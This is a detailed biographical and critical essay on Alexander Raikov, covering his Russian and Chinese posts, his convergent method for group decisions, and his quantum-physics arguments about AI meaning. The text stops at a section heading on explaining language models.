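# Alexander N. Raikov: his career and his work on decision support and artificial intelligence

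## Education, degrees, posts and honours

Alexander Nikolaevich Raikov (also written Aleksandr, or Raykov) is a Russian systems scientist who works on artificial intelligence and methods that help groups reach decisions. He is chief scientist of the Jinan Institute of Supercomputing Technology in Shandong province, China, according to his slides dated 26 March (Raikov, 2026). Before that he spent nearly half a century in Moscow, where he trained as a radio physicist, built computer systems for the state, and headed an analytical department in the Russian President's administration in the 1990s. He then combined research at the V.A. Trapeznikov Institute of Control Sciences with teaching and running a company. His publications centre on a "convergent method" for steering group discussions towards an agreed goal, a theory of the parts of meaning that software cannot formalise, and a design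 for AI that computes with light.

Most public information about his career comes from short profiles that he or his employers supplied to universities, publishers and conferences. The profiles give the same outline but differ on several dates and totals.

### Training and degrees

Raikov graduated from the Moscow Power Engineering Institute in 1974, in radio physics and electronics. According to his staff page at HSE University in Moscow, where he has held a post since 2004, he became a Candidate of Technical Sciences in 1982 with research on the automated classification of special-purpose documents. In 1993 he became a Doctor of Technical Sciences with research on automating office work in public authorities.

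Russia has two research degrees where most countries have one. The first, the Candidate of Sciences, is roughly a PhD. A standard note on HSE University staff pages, such as Alexey Kaperko's, places it at level 8 of the international classification of education, "doctoral or equivalent". The Doctor of Sciences usually takes years of further research and a second, larger dissertation, and many Russian scientists never take it. HSE likens it to the higher doctorates awarded in some other countries. Raikov's entry in *Author Biographies*, on the publisher MDPI's site, lists both "Doctor of Technical Sciences", his 1993 degree, and "PhD", his 1982 degree.

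Both degrees are in one official speciality, automated control systems. In Soviet usage the term covered machine control and also the computer systems that ministries and factories used to keep records and follow up orders. Raikov was building such systems for the government at the Voskhod research institute at the time, so his dissertations drew on the same kind of work as his job. None of the profiles gives the year he started at Voskhod.

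### The President's administration and the civil service rank

He moved from Voskhod to the President's administration, where he headed the Information-Analytical Department until 1999 and coordinated the presidential Situation Centre, a staffed room for bringing data, models and experts together so that leaders can decide quickly.

Sources differ on when this began. HSE University, *Author Biographies* and the profile on AMiner, a Chinese website that compiles researchers' records automatically, all give 1993. An older profile, REMIC's *Aleksandr Raykov*, written for a 2013 conference on corporate real estate, gives 1992 and dates the end of his earlier work on government systems to 1991. MDWiki's *Alexander Raikov*, an unsigned user draft, also gives 1992 and is the only one to date the Situation Centre role separately, to 1996–1999. The three profiles that give 1993 share much of their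 wording and probably derive from one text, so their majority is weaker evidence than it looks. Without a personnel record, the date can only be given as 1992 or 1993.

Raikov left state service with a class rank, which is somewhat like an army officer's rank and which Russian civil servants keep after they leave. There are five groups of ranks with three classes in each, and the third class is the lowest in its group. *Author Biographies* lists him as a State Advisor of the Russian Federation of the 3rd class, which belongs to the second-highest group. A March 2021 notice from the Institute of the Information Society, *Springer publishes a book by Alexander Raikov on the cognitive semantics*, instead calls him a "full state advisor" of the 3rd class. "Full" (or "active") state advisor is the name of the top group, so this rank is three steps higher. The institute was well placed to know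 his rank, since Raikov sat on its supervisory board. Still, the lower rank is the safer reading, because it appears in his own later profile and people seldom understate their rank in their own biographies.

### The Institute of Control Sciences and other Moscow posts

The Institute of Control Sciences of the Russian Academy of Sciences was founded in 1939 and turned 85 in June 2024, according to *Научные направления* ("Research directions"), the institute's book about its own work. It studies *upravlenie*, a Russian word for both the automatic control of machines and the management of organisations. Its research ranges from the mathematics of regulators to models of how people behave inside a firm or a ministry. That breadth explains how a specialist in government decision-making came to work at an institute with roots in automation.

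It is unclear when Raikov joined the institute. REMIC listed him as a leading researcher there in 2013. His undated slides on the institute's website, which cite work from 2012, give the same grade. They also cite the 2011 second edition of a Russian book on networked expertise (expert judgement collected and combined online), which he wrote with Dmitry Gubanov, Nikolai Korgin and Dmitry Novikov, all scientists at the institute. He was therefore collaborating with its staff by 2011, though this does not prove that he held a post there at the time.

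*Author Biographies* gives a much longer span of "over 30 years" in two roles, a chair at what is now MIREA – Russian Technological University and the research post at the institute. In 1994, thirty years before 2024, Raikov was running a department in the President's administration. The figure could be right if he taught or did research part-time alongside that job, which is common in Russia. No other profile mentions such an arrangement, and the earliest firm date for his work at the institute is 2013.

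The institute's catalogue lists Raikov under Laboratory 90 in its record of his *Philosophy of Knowledge* (2021), a chapter of his book on AI and meaning. The record is labelled "out of date", which could mean either that he had left or that the catalogue entry had been superseded, so the label doesn't show when he left.

Only Math-Net.Ru's *Raikov Alexander Nikolaevich*, an entry in a Russian index of mathematical publications, lists him as "Head Scientist Researcher", presumably a translation of *glavny nauchny sotrudnik*, the grade above leading researcher. The REMIC profile, his own slides, the notice of March 2021 and *Author Biographies* all list him as a leading researcher. Either he received a late promotion that his own biography omits or, as seems more likely, the index is wrong. Math-Net.Ru is also the only source to connect him with the academy's Institute of Philosophy.

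Alongside his research post, Raikov was general director of a company, NSA Ltd, from 2000 to 2021, and in 2013 he was also president of a non-profit, the analytical agency New Strategies. His research and his outside work overlapped. Slides from 2015 by Ermakov, Klimenko and colleagues list Raikov under the Institute of Control Sciences and three of his four co-authors under New Strategies.

He also held university posts:

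- At MIREA he was a professor in the department of intelligent technologies and systems. The profiles use several names for this one university, which was the Moscow Institute of Radio Engineering, Electronics and Automation in 2013 and is now MIREA – Russian Technological University.
- At HSE University he has been scientific head of a centre for the economics of real estate, which is why a property conference invited him to speak.
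- At Lomonosov Moscow State University he headed the artificial intelligence department of the National Centre of Digital Economy. Only AMiner has this post, without dates, but the March 2021 notice about his book credits the same centre as its source, so some connection existed by then.

He also belongs to several academies, including the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences, a voluntary association founded in 1990. Election to it carries much less weight than election to the Russian Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs the Institute of Control Sciences. People unfamiliar with the Russian system easily confuse the two.

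### The move to Jinan

In March 2021, the Institute of the Information Society still described Raikov as a leading researcher in Moscow. He had moved to China by 30 May 2024, when *Accelerating human–computer interaction through convergent conditions for LLM explanation* (Raikov, Giretti and colleagues, 2024) gave the Jinan institute as his only affiliation.

In 2023 Raikov and eight others published a conference paper about speeding up a fluid dynamics program on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. It is listed under *Alexander Raikov* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. One of the eight was Meng Guo, his co-author from Jinan on the 2024 paper. The topic is far from anything Raikov had published before, so he was probably already working with the Jinan group that year. The dblp entry still placed him at the Institute of Control Sciences in April 2024, but that affiliation is recorded for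 him rather than for the paper, and such records are often updated well after a move. His directorship at NSA Ltd ended in 2021, which fits an early departure, though he may have left the company for other reasons.

Jingshan Pan, the director of Raikov's new institute, is also deputy director of the Shandong Computer Science Center, which houses the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan. China's science ministry has approved eight such national centres, including the one in Jinan, according to Zhang Hu (2021) in *科教融合下高校大数据与人工智能学科建设的成果分享*, a presentation on university teaching in big data and AI. Another Russian, Alexander Arkhipov, is chief scientist of the institute's centre for intelligent media. He is an engineer with a doctorate from Kursk.

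### The two awards

Raikov lists two state honours, one from each country. The earlier is the Russian Government Prize in science and technology for 2006, which the government gives every year to scientists and specialists. According to a notice headed *Правительство РФ* ("Government of the Russian Federation"), the grounds for the prize include research that has led to new technology in wide industrial use, inventions that open new directions in engineering, and new methods in medicine. The prize is given more for practical results than for theory, so a builder of government information systems is a natural candidate.

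The evidence that Raikov won the prize is consistent, but all of it comes from him and from organisations he worked with or spoke for. These sources don't identify the work that earned the prize or the colleagues who shared it, and no government list naming him confirms the award. The lack of a listing may mean little. According to Наука в Сибири's *Премия Правительства РФ — сибирякам* (2013), the prime minister's order in the 2012 round covered thirty prizes for work on open subjects, while a separate order covered prizes for defence and security work. If the 2006 round worked the same way and Raikov's project touched on state security, his name would be missing from the open list, but both conditions are guesses. He was using the title in public by 2013, in profiles that former colleagues in government could easily have read, so a false claim would have been risky.

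The later honour is the Chinese Government Friendship Award for 2024. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua professor Nicolai Reshetikhin receives China's top honor for foreign experts* describes it as China's highest honour for foreign experts who have contributed to the country's modernisation. One hundred people received it on 30 September 2024. Raikov names himself as a laureate on his 2026 slides and in *Author Biographies*.

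Independent support for Raikov's claim to this award is indirect. Qilu University of Technology's *The school has added two more winners of the Chinese Government Friendship Award* (2024) announced that two foreign experts the university had recommended were among that year's hundred winners, but did not name them. The university merged in 2017 with the Shandong Academy of Sciences, which runs Raikov's employer, the supercomputing centre in Jinan, so he could well be one of the two.

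### Counts of papers and projects

The profiles also credit him with different amounts of work. Most of the differences disappear when the profiles are arranged by date.

| Profile | Date | Papers | Books | Patents | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMIC | 2013 | over 300 | 6 | 9 | more than 50 |
| MDWiki (unsigned draft) | 2016 or later | over 350 | 6 | 9 | about 100 |
| HSE University | 2021 or later | over 450 | 10 | 9 | about 60 |
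| AMiner | 2021 or later | about 500 | 10 | 9 | about 60 |
| *Author Biographies* | late 2024 or 2025 | about 500 | 17 | 11 | about 60 |

The paper counts rise steadily, by about nineteen a year between 2013 and 2021. That rate is high but possible for someone who often writes for conferences and with co-authors. The project counts go from 50 to 100 and then back to 60, which cannot happen with a running total, and the figure of 100 appears only in the unsigned draft. About 60 is the better number, though it has not changed in several years and may have been copied from one version of the biography to the next. The book count is also odd, because it rose from 10 to 17 while the total number of publications stayed at about 500.

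Public databases cannot confirm the totals. The dblp entry lists nine items, but dblp covers only computer science and includes little in Russian. AMiner lists 104 papers under his name, some of which are almost certainly not his. The first eight it displays include an article in *Galaxies*, an astronomy journal, and a paper in the proceedings of a 2021 astronomy conference. His training, posts and other publications show no connection to astronomy, and dblp lists no astronomy papers under his name. AMiner's software has most likely merged his record with that of an astronomer called Raikov, so its figures of 628 citations and an h-index of 15 (fifteen papers with at least fifteen citations each) may include another scientist's work. AMiner also presents his 1974 qualification as his present job, describing him as "currently a Specialty Engineer-Radio Physicist".

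## Government work and the convergent method for group decisions

Raikov's convergent method is a way of running meetings so that a group settles on a goal and a plan within a day or two. He built it into situation centres, and most of the uses he reports are strategy sessions for governments and companies.

### Situation centres

*Convergent Cognitype for Speeding-up the Strategic Conversation*, Raikov's 2008 conference paper, describes the smallest situation centre as one room with a table for the executive, a moderator, a screen and projector, an electronic whiteboard, microphones, keyboards, cameras and servers. The staff watch for unusual events, brief executives, analyse data on maps and connect the room to other sites. Raikov thought the room's purpose was to get people thinking together and its main benefit was saving time. He objected to the view that it is just the point where all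 of an organisation's data cables meet.

Russia has situation centres at many levels. The 2015 slides by Ermakov and colleagues show separate centres for the President, the Government and the Security Council, as well as others for state bodies, local authorities and companies, and some that are mobile. Raikov (2010), in *The New Paradigm of the Situation Centers Development*, proposed linking the centres into a network because participants increasingly could not travel to one room. He also wanted designers to spend less effort on databases and more on drawing out what experts know.

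### The President's centre and later projects

According to his profiles, Raikov coordinated the President's centre in the 1990s. They do not specify what he designed there, which decisions the centre supported, or whether anyone in it used his method. "Coordinator" could mean he ran the centre or liaised between it and other departments.

According to HSE University, Raikov and his team have worked since 1999 for the President's administration, the ministries of education and economic development, the city of Moscow and the Republic of Kazakhstan. The unsigned MDWiki draft also lists the oil-producing Khanty-Mansi district in Siberia and the science towns of Fryazino and Korolyov. Neither source gives titles, dates or budgets for the individual projects.

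In the 2008 paper, Raikov lists strategies for rebuilding developed districts of Moscow, for the Russian information technology market and for a Russian–Israeli science partnership. He also lists work on education, health, housing, youth policy and regional policy on religion, and names company clients, including the Tyumen Oil Company and a bearing factory in Kursk. The Moscow strategy was presumably part of the city government's contract. The profiles mention Kazakhstan without describing what he did for it.

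He probably ran much of this work through New Strategies, the agency he headed. According to the MDWiki draft, his presidency of the agency and the projects both began in 2000, though HSE University credits only "his team". People from the agency also helped turn the method into software. One of them, S. A. Panfilov, co-wrote *Convergent decision support system with genetic algorithms and cognitive simulation* (2013) with him.

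### From a goal to a plan

In 2009 Raikov published a 245-page book on the method, *Konvergentnoe upravlenie i podderzhka reshenii* ("Convergent Management and Decision Support"). Some English lists call it *Convergent Control* because *upravlenie* can mean either "management" or "control". The 2008 paper has the clearest short account of how a session runs.

The group usually has 5 to 35 members, mostly managers who know the organisation well. They spend four to eight hours in discussion, spread over one to three days, and a moderator takes them through a fixed order:

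1. Agree on the main goal and break it down into a tree of smaller goals.
2. List the factors that matter: strengths and weaknesses inside the organisation, opportunities and threats outside it.
3. Estimate how strongly each factor affects the others, which produces a cognitive map.
4. Name the problems and rank them.
5. Use the map to compare courses of action, and write the best one up as a plan.

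Members answer the moderator's questions in five to seven words, then briefly discuss any answer that others find unclear. They also have to settle what the organisation controls and what lies outside it. Raikov found that this takes about 10% of the schedule in a large corporation and up to 25% in a government body. He opposes majority voting because those who lose go back to work with little desire to carry out the plan.

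As a made-up example of how the map works, suppose a factory's managers agree that training affects the number of skilled staff with a weight of 0.5 and output with a weight of 0.2, and that skilled staff affect output with a weight of 0.8. Raising training by 1 then raises output by 0.2 directly and by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through the extra skilled staff, or 0.6 in all. When the group picks an action and works out its effect in this way, it is solving the direct problem.

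The inverse problem starts from the desired result. Say the managers want output to rise by 0.3 and can use training (a) or direct hiring of skilled staff (b). Any pair that satisfies 0.6a + 0.8b = 0.3 will work. They could use training alone (a = 0.5), hiring alone (b = 0.375), or a mix of the two. To choose, they need another condition, such as the lowest cost.

Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it may have no solution, several solutions, or a solution that changes sharply when the data change slightly. The factory can face all three. If neither training nor hiring can rise by more than 1, output can rise by at most 1.4, so a target of 2 has no solution. The target of 0.3 has many solutions. If the managers choose the cheapest one, a small correction to one cost estimate can reverse the plan. The cheapest plan is all hiring when a unit of hiring costs 1.30 times as much as a unit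 of training, but all training when it costs 1.37 times as much.

Real maps have many more factors, so Raikov searches the options with a genetic algorithm. The program starts with a set of random plans and scores each by how close it brings the group to its goal. It keeps the better ones, combines parts of them into new plans, makes a few random changes and repeats. With ten factors to adjust and seven possible settings for each, there are about 282 million combinations, too many for a group to discuss but manageable for a program. A genetic algorithm often finds a good plan but can't guarantee the best one. For a map as simple as the factory's, standard linear programming would give the exact optimum.

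### Rules for convergence and their link to topology

Raikov combined these existing tools and added a set of rules meant to keep a discussion moving towards its goal. In the 2008 version, the moderator separates goals, resources and actions, and sorts the goals into main, internal and external ones, even if they are still vague. The means must be divided into a finite number of parts. The moderator also checks the links between resources and goals and makes sure that nobody dismisses small factors. In *Accelerating Decision-Making in Transport Emergency with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Raikov added that the goals should form a three-level tree, ranked by importance.

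He derives the rules from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and continuity without measuring distance. This makes some sense because concepts such as "trust" and "reputation" have no measurable distance between them. He relies mainly on two properties. A space is compact if any collection of open regions that covers it contains a finite number of regions that still cover it. A space is Hausdorff if any two of its points have regions around them that don't overlap. In a meeting, compactness becomes the rule that a finite list of factors must cover the whole problem, and the Hausdorff property becomes the rule that participants must be able to tell any two factors apart.

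The mathematical background is a theorem about a continuous rule that turns actions into results, with no two actions giving the same result. If the actions form a compact space and the results a Hausdorff one, then working backwards from results to actions is stable, meaning that a small change in the desired result requires only a small change in the action. Inverse problems often lack this stability, and Raikov cites the Soviet mathematician V. K. Ivanov's 1969 paper on ill-posed problems in topological spaces.

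To apply the theorem to a meeting, someone would have to define the two spaces and the rule that connects them, then show that different actions always give different results. Raikov doesn't do this for any actual meeting, and the last step would fail in the factory example. Training and hiring levels between 0 and 1 form a compact space and output levels form a Hausdorff one, but many plans produce the same output. The compactness and Hausdorff conditions are also too easy to meet, because any finite list of distinct factors satisfies both if each factor is treated as its own region, even when every factor is irrelevant.

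Raikov has also changed his description of what the conditions guarantee. In 2008 and 2020 he called them necessary but not sufficient. In the abstract of *Distributed expert evaluation for decision support* (Raikov, 2010), he called them "sufficient". Neither description is quite right mathematically. The factory shows that the conditions aren't sufficient, and compactness isn't necessary either, because halving a number stably undoes doubling it even though the number line is not compact.

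He acknowledged the looseness in 2008, when he called his diagram of the meeting a "metaphor" and a "figurative improvisation". The topology is best read as a metaphor too. The rules are sensible, and an experienced facilitator could defend most of them without mathematics.

### Entropy and the stability of a meeting

Raikov uses thermodynamics even more loosely. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and he treats a meeting as a system that produces disorder and exchanges it with its surroundings. Confused or conflicting wishes create disorder within the group, while things like customers' changing demands add to it from outside. He argues that a group which shuts itself off will accumulate disorder until the discussion breaks down, so it has to let information in and out.

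He expresses this as a condition for stability, which in simplified notation is

P × P′ + D × D′ < 0

P is the level of order in the organisation, including its plans, procedures and schedule. D is the disorder produced inside the organisation minus the disorder arriving from outside. The dash marks a rate of change. The left-hand side is the rate at which ½P² + ½D² changes, so the condition requires that sum to keep falling. Control engineers use a quantity of this kind, called a Lyapunov function, to prove that a machine will settle after a disturbance.

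In an invented example, P is 0.5 and rising at 0.1, while D is 0.2 and falling at 0.3. Multiplying each value by its rate of change gives 0.05 and −0.06, which sum to −0.01, so the meeting counts as stable. If P rises at 0.2 instead, the sum is 0.04 and the meeting counts as unstable.

From this Raikov concludes that a moderator should watch how open the topic is, how rigid the timetable is, how quickly both are changing and how much confusion the group is generating. The advice is reasonable, but the formula adds little to it. He gives no units for order or disorder and no way to measure them in a group. He also turns temperature, which has a definite meaning in physics, into a "normalization coefficient". Taken literally, the formula implies that a plan threatens stability as it gets clearer, because P and P′ are then both positive. P covers the plan as well as the timetable, so this is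 hard to read as only a warning against rigid schedules.

The same paper includes an uncertainty relation for the "energy" of people's wishes, modelled on Heisenberg's, but Raikov doesn't give the value of its constant. He introduces the physical picture "hypothetically", and all of it is hypothetical. The slides he presented with colleagues from New Strategies in 2015 still included the stability inequality. Only the cognitive map and the genetic algorithm in the method calculate anything.

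### Networked expertise

The convergent method began with people in one room. To extend it to people who may never meet, Raikov turned to networked expertise, or e-expertise, the subject of his 2014 book with Gubanov, Korgin and Novikov. *E-Expertise* defines expertise as the study of a subject that requires special knowledge and ends in a reasoned report. The networked form ranges from written comments and surveys with rating scales to online brainstorming and strategic meetings with a moderator.

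The book's main argument is that a network lets the leader who has to decide, whom the authors call the Principal, put a question directly to any expert or professional group. Leaders usually hear from experts through advisers, who "filter" and "dose" what reaches them. In his 2010 article on situation centres, Raikov also made a political case for expert networks, arguing that they would give citizens a larger part in state decisions, raise trust in the authorities and offer professional groups a legitimate way to lobby.

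Gubanov and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Experts lose direct contact with each other. A large group may include people who know little about the case, and its opinions may never converge. Finding the right experts is hard. Some participants may also want a particular result. For example, an expert who thinks a project deserves 6 out of 10 may score it 10 to raise the average.

The book has a chapter on this kind of manipulation, a subject close to the field of Novikov, the most senior of the co-authors. His 1998 doctoral thesis dealt with incentives in "active systems", meaning organisations whose members pursue their own aims. According to ICS RAS's *Novikov D. A*, his page on the Institute of Control Sciences website, he was the institute's deputy director for research when the book came out and became director in 2016. He is now a chief researcher there and a full member of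 the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Manipulation is a serious problem for the convergent method too. A meeting may converge because its members have come to agree, or because the people with the most at stake have steered it. The rules Raikov listed in 2008 and 2020 include no safeguard against such steering.

### Applied studies and the evidence

One of the larger published applications is a survey of the digital technology needs of different parts of the Russian economy. Raikov, Ermakov and Merkulov (2019), in *Assessments of the Economic Sectors Needs in Digital Technologies*, compared nine sectors with nine groups of "end-to-end" technologies, the Russian government's term for technologies that cut across industries. The resulting 81-cell table was meant to show where state support should go first. The experts used about 30 criteria arranged in a three-level tree, and the team used cognitive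 maps to handle factors that were hard to quantify.

Raikov and colleagues then checked the maps and the experts' reliability against databases of Russian media articles. This check is weak because the press writes most about fashionable technologies and the experts read the same press, so the two may agree only because both followed the fashion. The abstract mentions no comparison with an ordinary expert panel.

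The 2020 paper on transport emergencies makes the strongest claim for the method. Raikov writes that strategic meetings are four to five times shorter when they follow his conditions, and that some went from four days to one day or even four hours. But he doesn't say how many meetings he compared, how he chose them, or whether the groups had equally difficult problems. He also doesn't compare the quality of the decisions. The figures are slightly inconsistent too, since going from four eight-hour days to four hours is an eightfold cut.

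The same paper describes a session on planning tourism development in a very large city. The participants ran 35 brainstorming sessions at the same time. They found about 70 factors, reduced them to 15, estimated the links between them, and solved the direct and inverse problems, all in four hours. They had to cut the list because 70 factors allow up to 4,830 one-way links between different factors, while 15 allow only 210. The case shows that a group can complete the whole procedure in half a working day, but not that the method made them faster, because no similar group tackled the same task without it.

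Raikov also tested whether software could draft the map. He trained a neural network on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,868 documents, and with the largest set it identified the map's factors with 93% accuracy. He doesn't explain what counted as a correct factor. Even if the figure is right, a group with a well-prepared map may still make a poor decision.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't report a use in a real transport emergency. Rescuers speak of a "golden hour" after an accident, when treatment is most likely to save lives, and Raikov accepts that a four-hour meeting is far too long. He thinks automatic mapping could cut the work to minutes, but leaves emergency meetings for future research.

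His later publications repeat the claim that the method speeds up decisions and extend it to new fields, including a 2024 proposal by Raikov and colleagues for explaining the output of language models. In the abstract of a two-page chapter, Raikov (2021), in *Applications*, wrote that practice had already confirmed the approach, but gave no figures.

His meetings may well be shorter, but a trained moderator, a fixed agenda and a limit of seven words per answer would speed up most meetings even without the topology. A researcher could test what the convergent rules add by giving several groups the same planning task and equally skilled moderators, having half the groups follow the rules, and asking outside judges to rate the plans.

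## Cognitive semantics and the difference between weak and strong AI

Raikov's meetings depend on people contributing something that software cannot, such as a hunch about which partner to trust. Raikov (2021) tried to explain this contribution in *Cognitive Semantics of Artificial Intelligence*. The book has 24 chapters in 128 pages and covers philosophy, quantum physics and cosmology quickly, with three pages on the "entanglement" of thought.

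### Two kinds of meaning

Raikov divides the meaning of an AI model into two parts. Denotative semantics is the part that people can express formally, in data, rules or logic. In the chapter *Formalized Semantics* he writes that consciousness and thinking produce formal objects, usually discrete ones, which make up this part. Cognitive semantics, which includes feeling and intuition, is the part that nobody can formalise. He attributes it to non-local, subatomic and relativistic effects.

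In the factory example above, the arrow from training to output and its weight of 0.2 are denotative, while a manager's lingering unease about that arrow after a training course went badly years ago is cognitive.

Raikov sees a long tradition behind the idea. He lists philosophers of knowledge from Aristotle through Kant to Husserl, and says most of them paid attention to knowledge that is hard to formalize.

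"Cognitive semantics" has a different meaning in linguistics, where George Lakoff, Leonard Talmy and others treat the meaning of a word as a concept in the speaker's mind, shaped by perception and bodily experience. For example, English speakers say that prices "rise" because they understand quantity in terms of height. Like Raikov, these linguists distrust formal logic as an account of meaning, but they describe meanings in ordinary words and diagrams without appealing to physics.

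Oleg Kuznetsov, a laboratory head at the Institute of Control Sciences, gives his own version in *Проблема понимания и искусственный интеллект* ("The Problem of Understanding and Artificial Intelligence"), where he defines understanding as interpretation in terms of a person's picture of the world. He argues that meanings form before concepts and rest on biological and social goals. On this view, a hungry baby could grasp what milk means before having any concept of milk. Kuznetsov also connects his theory to strong AI, but it suggests a different research programme. A machine would need goals and surroundings to act in, and engineers can try to give a robot both with ordinary computers.

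### The argument from physics

Raikov's case has four steps:

1. Thinking depends on physical processes in the body and beyond it.
2. Some of these processes are quantum or non-local, which means that they link distant things directly.
3. Logic and neural networks cannot represent such processes.
4. AI therefore needs another route to meaning.

He takes the first step quickly. In *Cosmomicrophysical Thinking*, another chapter of the book, he notes that neurons consist of atoms and concludes that thinking depends on "various cosmic and quantum fields". In 2024, Raikov and colleagues put the number of atoms in a neuron at about 10¹⁵ and the number of connections between the atoms of the body and brain at 10⁵⁰. Counting pairs of atoms quickly produces huge numbers, but a pair of atoms is not a connection that affects thought.

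But everything consists of atoms, including computer chips. A chip's transistors rely on quantum mechanics, yet a programmer can explain what a spreadsheet does without mentioning electrons. Similarly, the Moon's gravity acts on every brain, and psychologists safely ignore it. To show that thinking needs quantum effects, Raikov would have to find something about thought that a quantum description explains and an ordinary description of neurons and their signals leaves out. Another problem with his argument is that if atoms were enough to give a brain cognitive semantics, they would give it to digital computers as well.

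Raikov and his 2024 co-authors cite an opposing view, a report on AI consciousness by Butlin and colleagues (2023), which starts from the assumption that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. They reply that they are "prone to think" natural and artificial things will always differ, since natural ones mostly have fractal patterns and artefacts usually have regular shapes. They also quote Federico Faggin, a pioneer of the microprocessor, who holds that computers have no access to the comprehension that consciousness brings. Neither reply gives a reason to think that neurons use quantum effects.

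For non-locality, Raikov relies on entanglement, in which measurements on two distant particles match more closely than any instructions carried from a common source could explain. Raikov (2022), in *Subjectivity of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with David Hume's account of causation, in which a cause comes before its effect and is adjacent to it. He writes that a change in one particle instantly changes the other, in breach of relativity, though he leaves open whether this counts as causation. But entanglement can't carry a message, faster than light or otherwise, because whoever measures one particle gets a random result and can't choose what the other will show.

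Entanglement is also hard to sustain in a brain because contact with the surroundings destroys it, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence would take at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in neurons, which work on a scale of thousandths of a second or longer. Supporters of quantum theories of mind dispute his assumptions. Raikov and colleagues don't address the problem, and they list decoherence alongside entanglement among the effects that might enrich an AI's meaning. Raikov is more careful in *Entanglement of Thought*, where he calls quantum methods only "promising".

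The third step of his definition is a problem because quantum mechanics and relativity are among the most exactly formalised theories in science. Digital computers can calculate how a quantum system behaves, though they are limited by the computing resources this requires. An exact simulation of 50 quantum bits generally takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, and each further bit doubles that. So cognitive semantics cannot consist of quantum effects and also be impossible to formalise in principle.

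Raikov and colleagues call the subjective side of AI "computationally irreducible". The term normally describes a process whose outcome can't be predicted faster than by running it step by step. Digital computers can easily run some very simple programs that appear to have this property.

Raikov could make a better case without the physics. A complete description of a pain doesn't cause pain, and a program can predict that a film will make people cry without feeling sad itself. If he means that software lacks feelings, many philosophers would agree with him, but he would then have to show that some other kind of machine has them.

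Since nobody can write cognitive semantics down, Raikov wants to reach it in an "indirect way". He suggests using electromagnetic waves, quantum fields, beams of light, the control of chaos and the recognition of cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of energy from the early universe that astronomers have never detected. In *Quantum Semantics* he imagines describing objects by duplicating them completely, as "atomic twins". Quantum theory rules out a machine that perfectly copies any unknown quantum state. Even someone who built a less exact twin of a brain would understand it no better than the original.

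The other indirect route is to keep people in the process, as the convergent method does, so that they contribute the feelings while the software handles the formal part. This is far more practical, and it works whether or not the physics is right.

### Strong AI as the opposite of weak AI

In *Слабый vs Сильный искусственный интеллект* ("Weak vs Strong Artificial Intelligence"), published a year before the book, Raikov (2020) calls traditional systems weak AI and equates strong AI with artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. He describes strong AI as "a kind of opposite" of weak AI rather than a later stage of it, an informal and non-causal space that involves inverse problems, topology and analogies from quantum physics. On this view, more data and faster chips will improve weak AI but never produce strong AI. He says that to release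 the power of strong AI, people have to combine it with weak AI and take part directly.

He says that power is tens of orders of magnitude greater than weak AI's. The abstract gives no calculation. He may be comparing his 10⁵⁰ connections between atoms with the trillion or so parameters of a large neural network, which would give a ratio of about 10³⁸. But the number of parts is a poor measure of what a system can do, since a kilogram of sand has far more atoms than a chip has transistors but cannot run a program.

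Raikov adds that elements of strong AI already speed up collective creative work many times over. He seems to mean his own meetings, which would make a group of people using software partly strong AI. Digital AI could then never become strong AI, because no program includes the people. The claim that it can't would be true by definition and would predict little about what software will be able to do.

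Other Russian researchers define the terms differently. Igor Kalyaev, in *Как измерить искусственный интеллект?* ("How to Measure Artificial Intelligence?"), points out that neither "weak" nor "strong" AI has a generally accepted definition and proposes comparing AI systems by measuring their "power". Dubrovsky (2021), in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* ("The Task of Creating General AI and the Problem of Consciousness"), describes general AI as a system that approaches the functional capabilities of natural intelligence. A system can approach those capabilities gradually, so Dubrovsky's definition leaves room for weak AI to develop into general AI.

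Raikov sometimes writes this way himself. In *Cognitive Structures*, his criteria for AI that models the human mind include free will and self-awareness. They also include learning, a large knowledge base and real-time operation, which engineers can improve gradually. In slides dated 19 November 2022 for a lecture in Khanty-Mansiysk, he describes strong AI in terms close to the usual meaning of general AI, as a system that teaches itself, solves many kinds of problems, explains its answers and does much, though not everything, better than people.

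### The mathematics and physics results of 2026

In the same slides, Raikov credits today's AI with fast recognition, annotating events and answering simple questions, under the label "hammer". He says it does one task at a time, cannot explain its decisions and needs a lot of computation. He assigns generating ideas and making scientific discoveries to strong AI. He gave the lecture eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but he kept a version of this view afterwards. In 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that language models and similar methods remain limited by "the retrospective field of information", that is, records of the past.

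In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). In "TheoPhysEval" (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 final answers right and found errors in several of the human solutions.

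These results refute the division of labour on Raikov's slides. Digital AI can make major discoveries, and this proof was not in any record of the past. Every line of the proof is a discrete formal object, so in Raikov's terms it is entirely denotative. Raikov could fairly point out that a person took part. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). But Alpöge was working with a digital model, and neither needed quantum or optical hardware to supply missing meaning.

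Both tests used exact questions with checkable answers, but Raikov is mostly interested in problems that have neither. He and his 2024 co-authors describe goals that are inaccurate and that nobody can extrapolate from experience. For example, a regional government that wants a better youth policy, one of Raikov's cases, first has to decide what "better" means. It may have no data on some options, and it can't use a proof checker to determine when it has finished. The 2026 results don't show that digital AI can handle such problems alone, and they have no bearing on whether software feels anything.

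### Explaining language models

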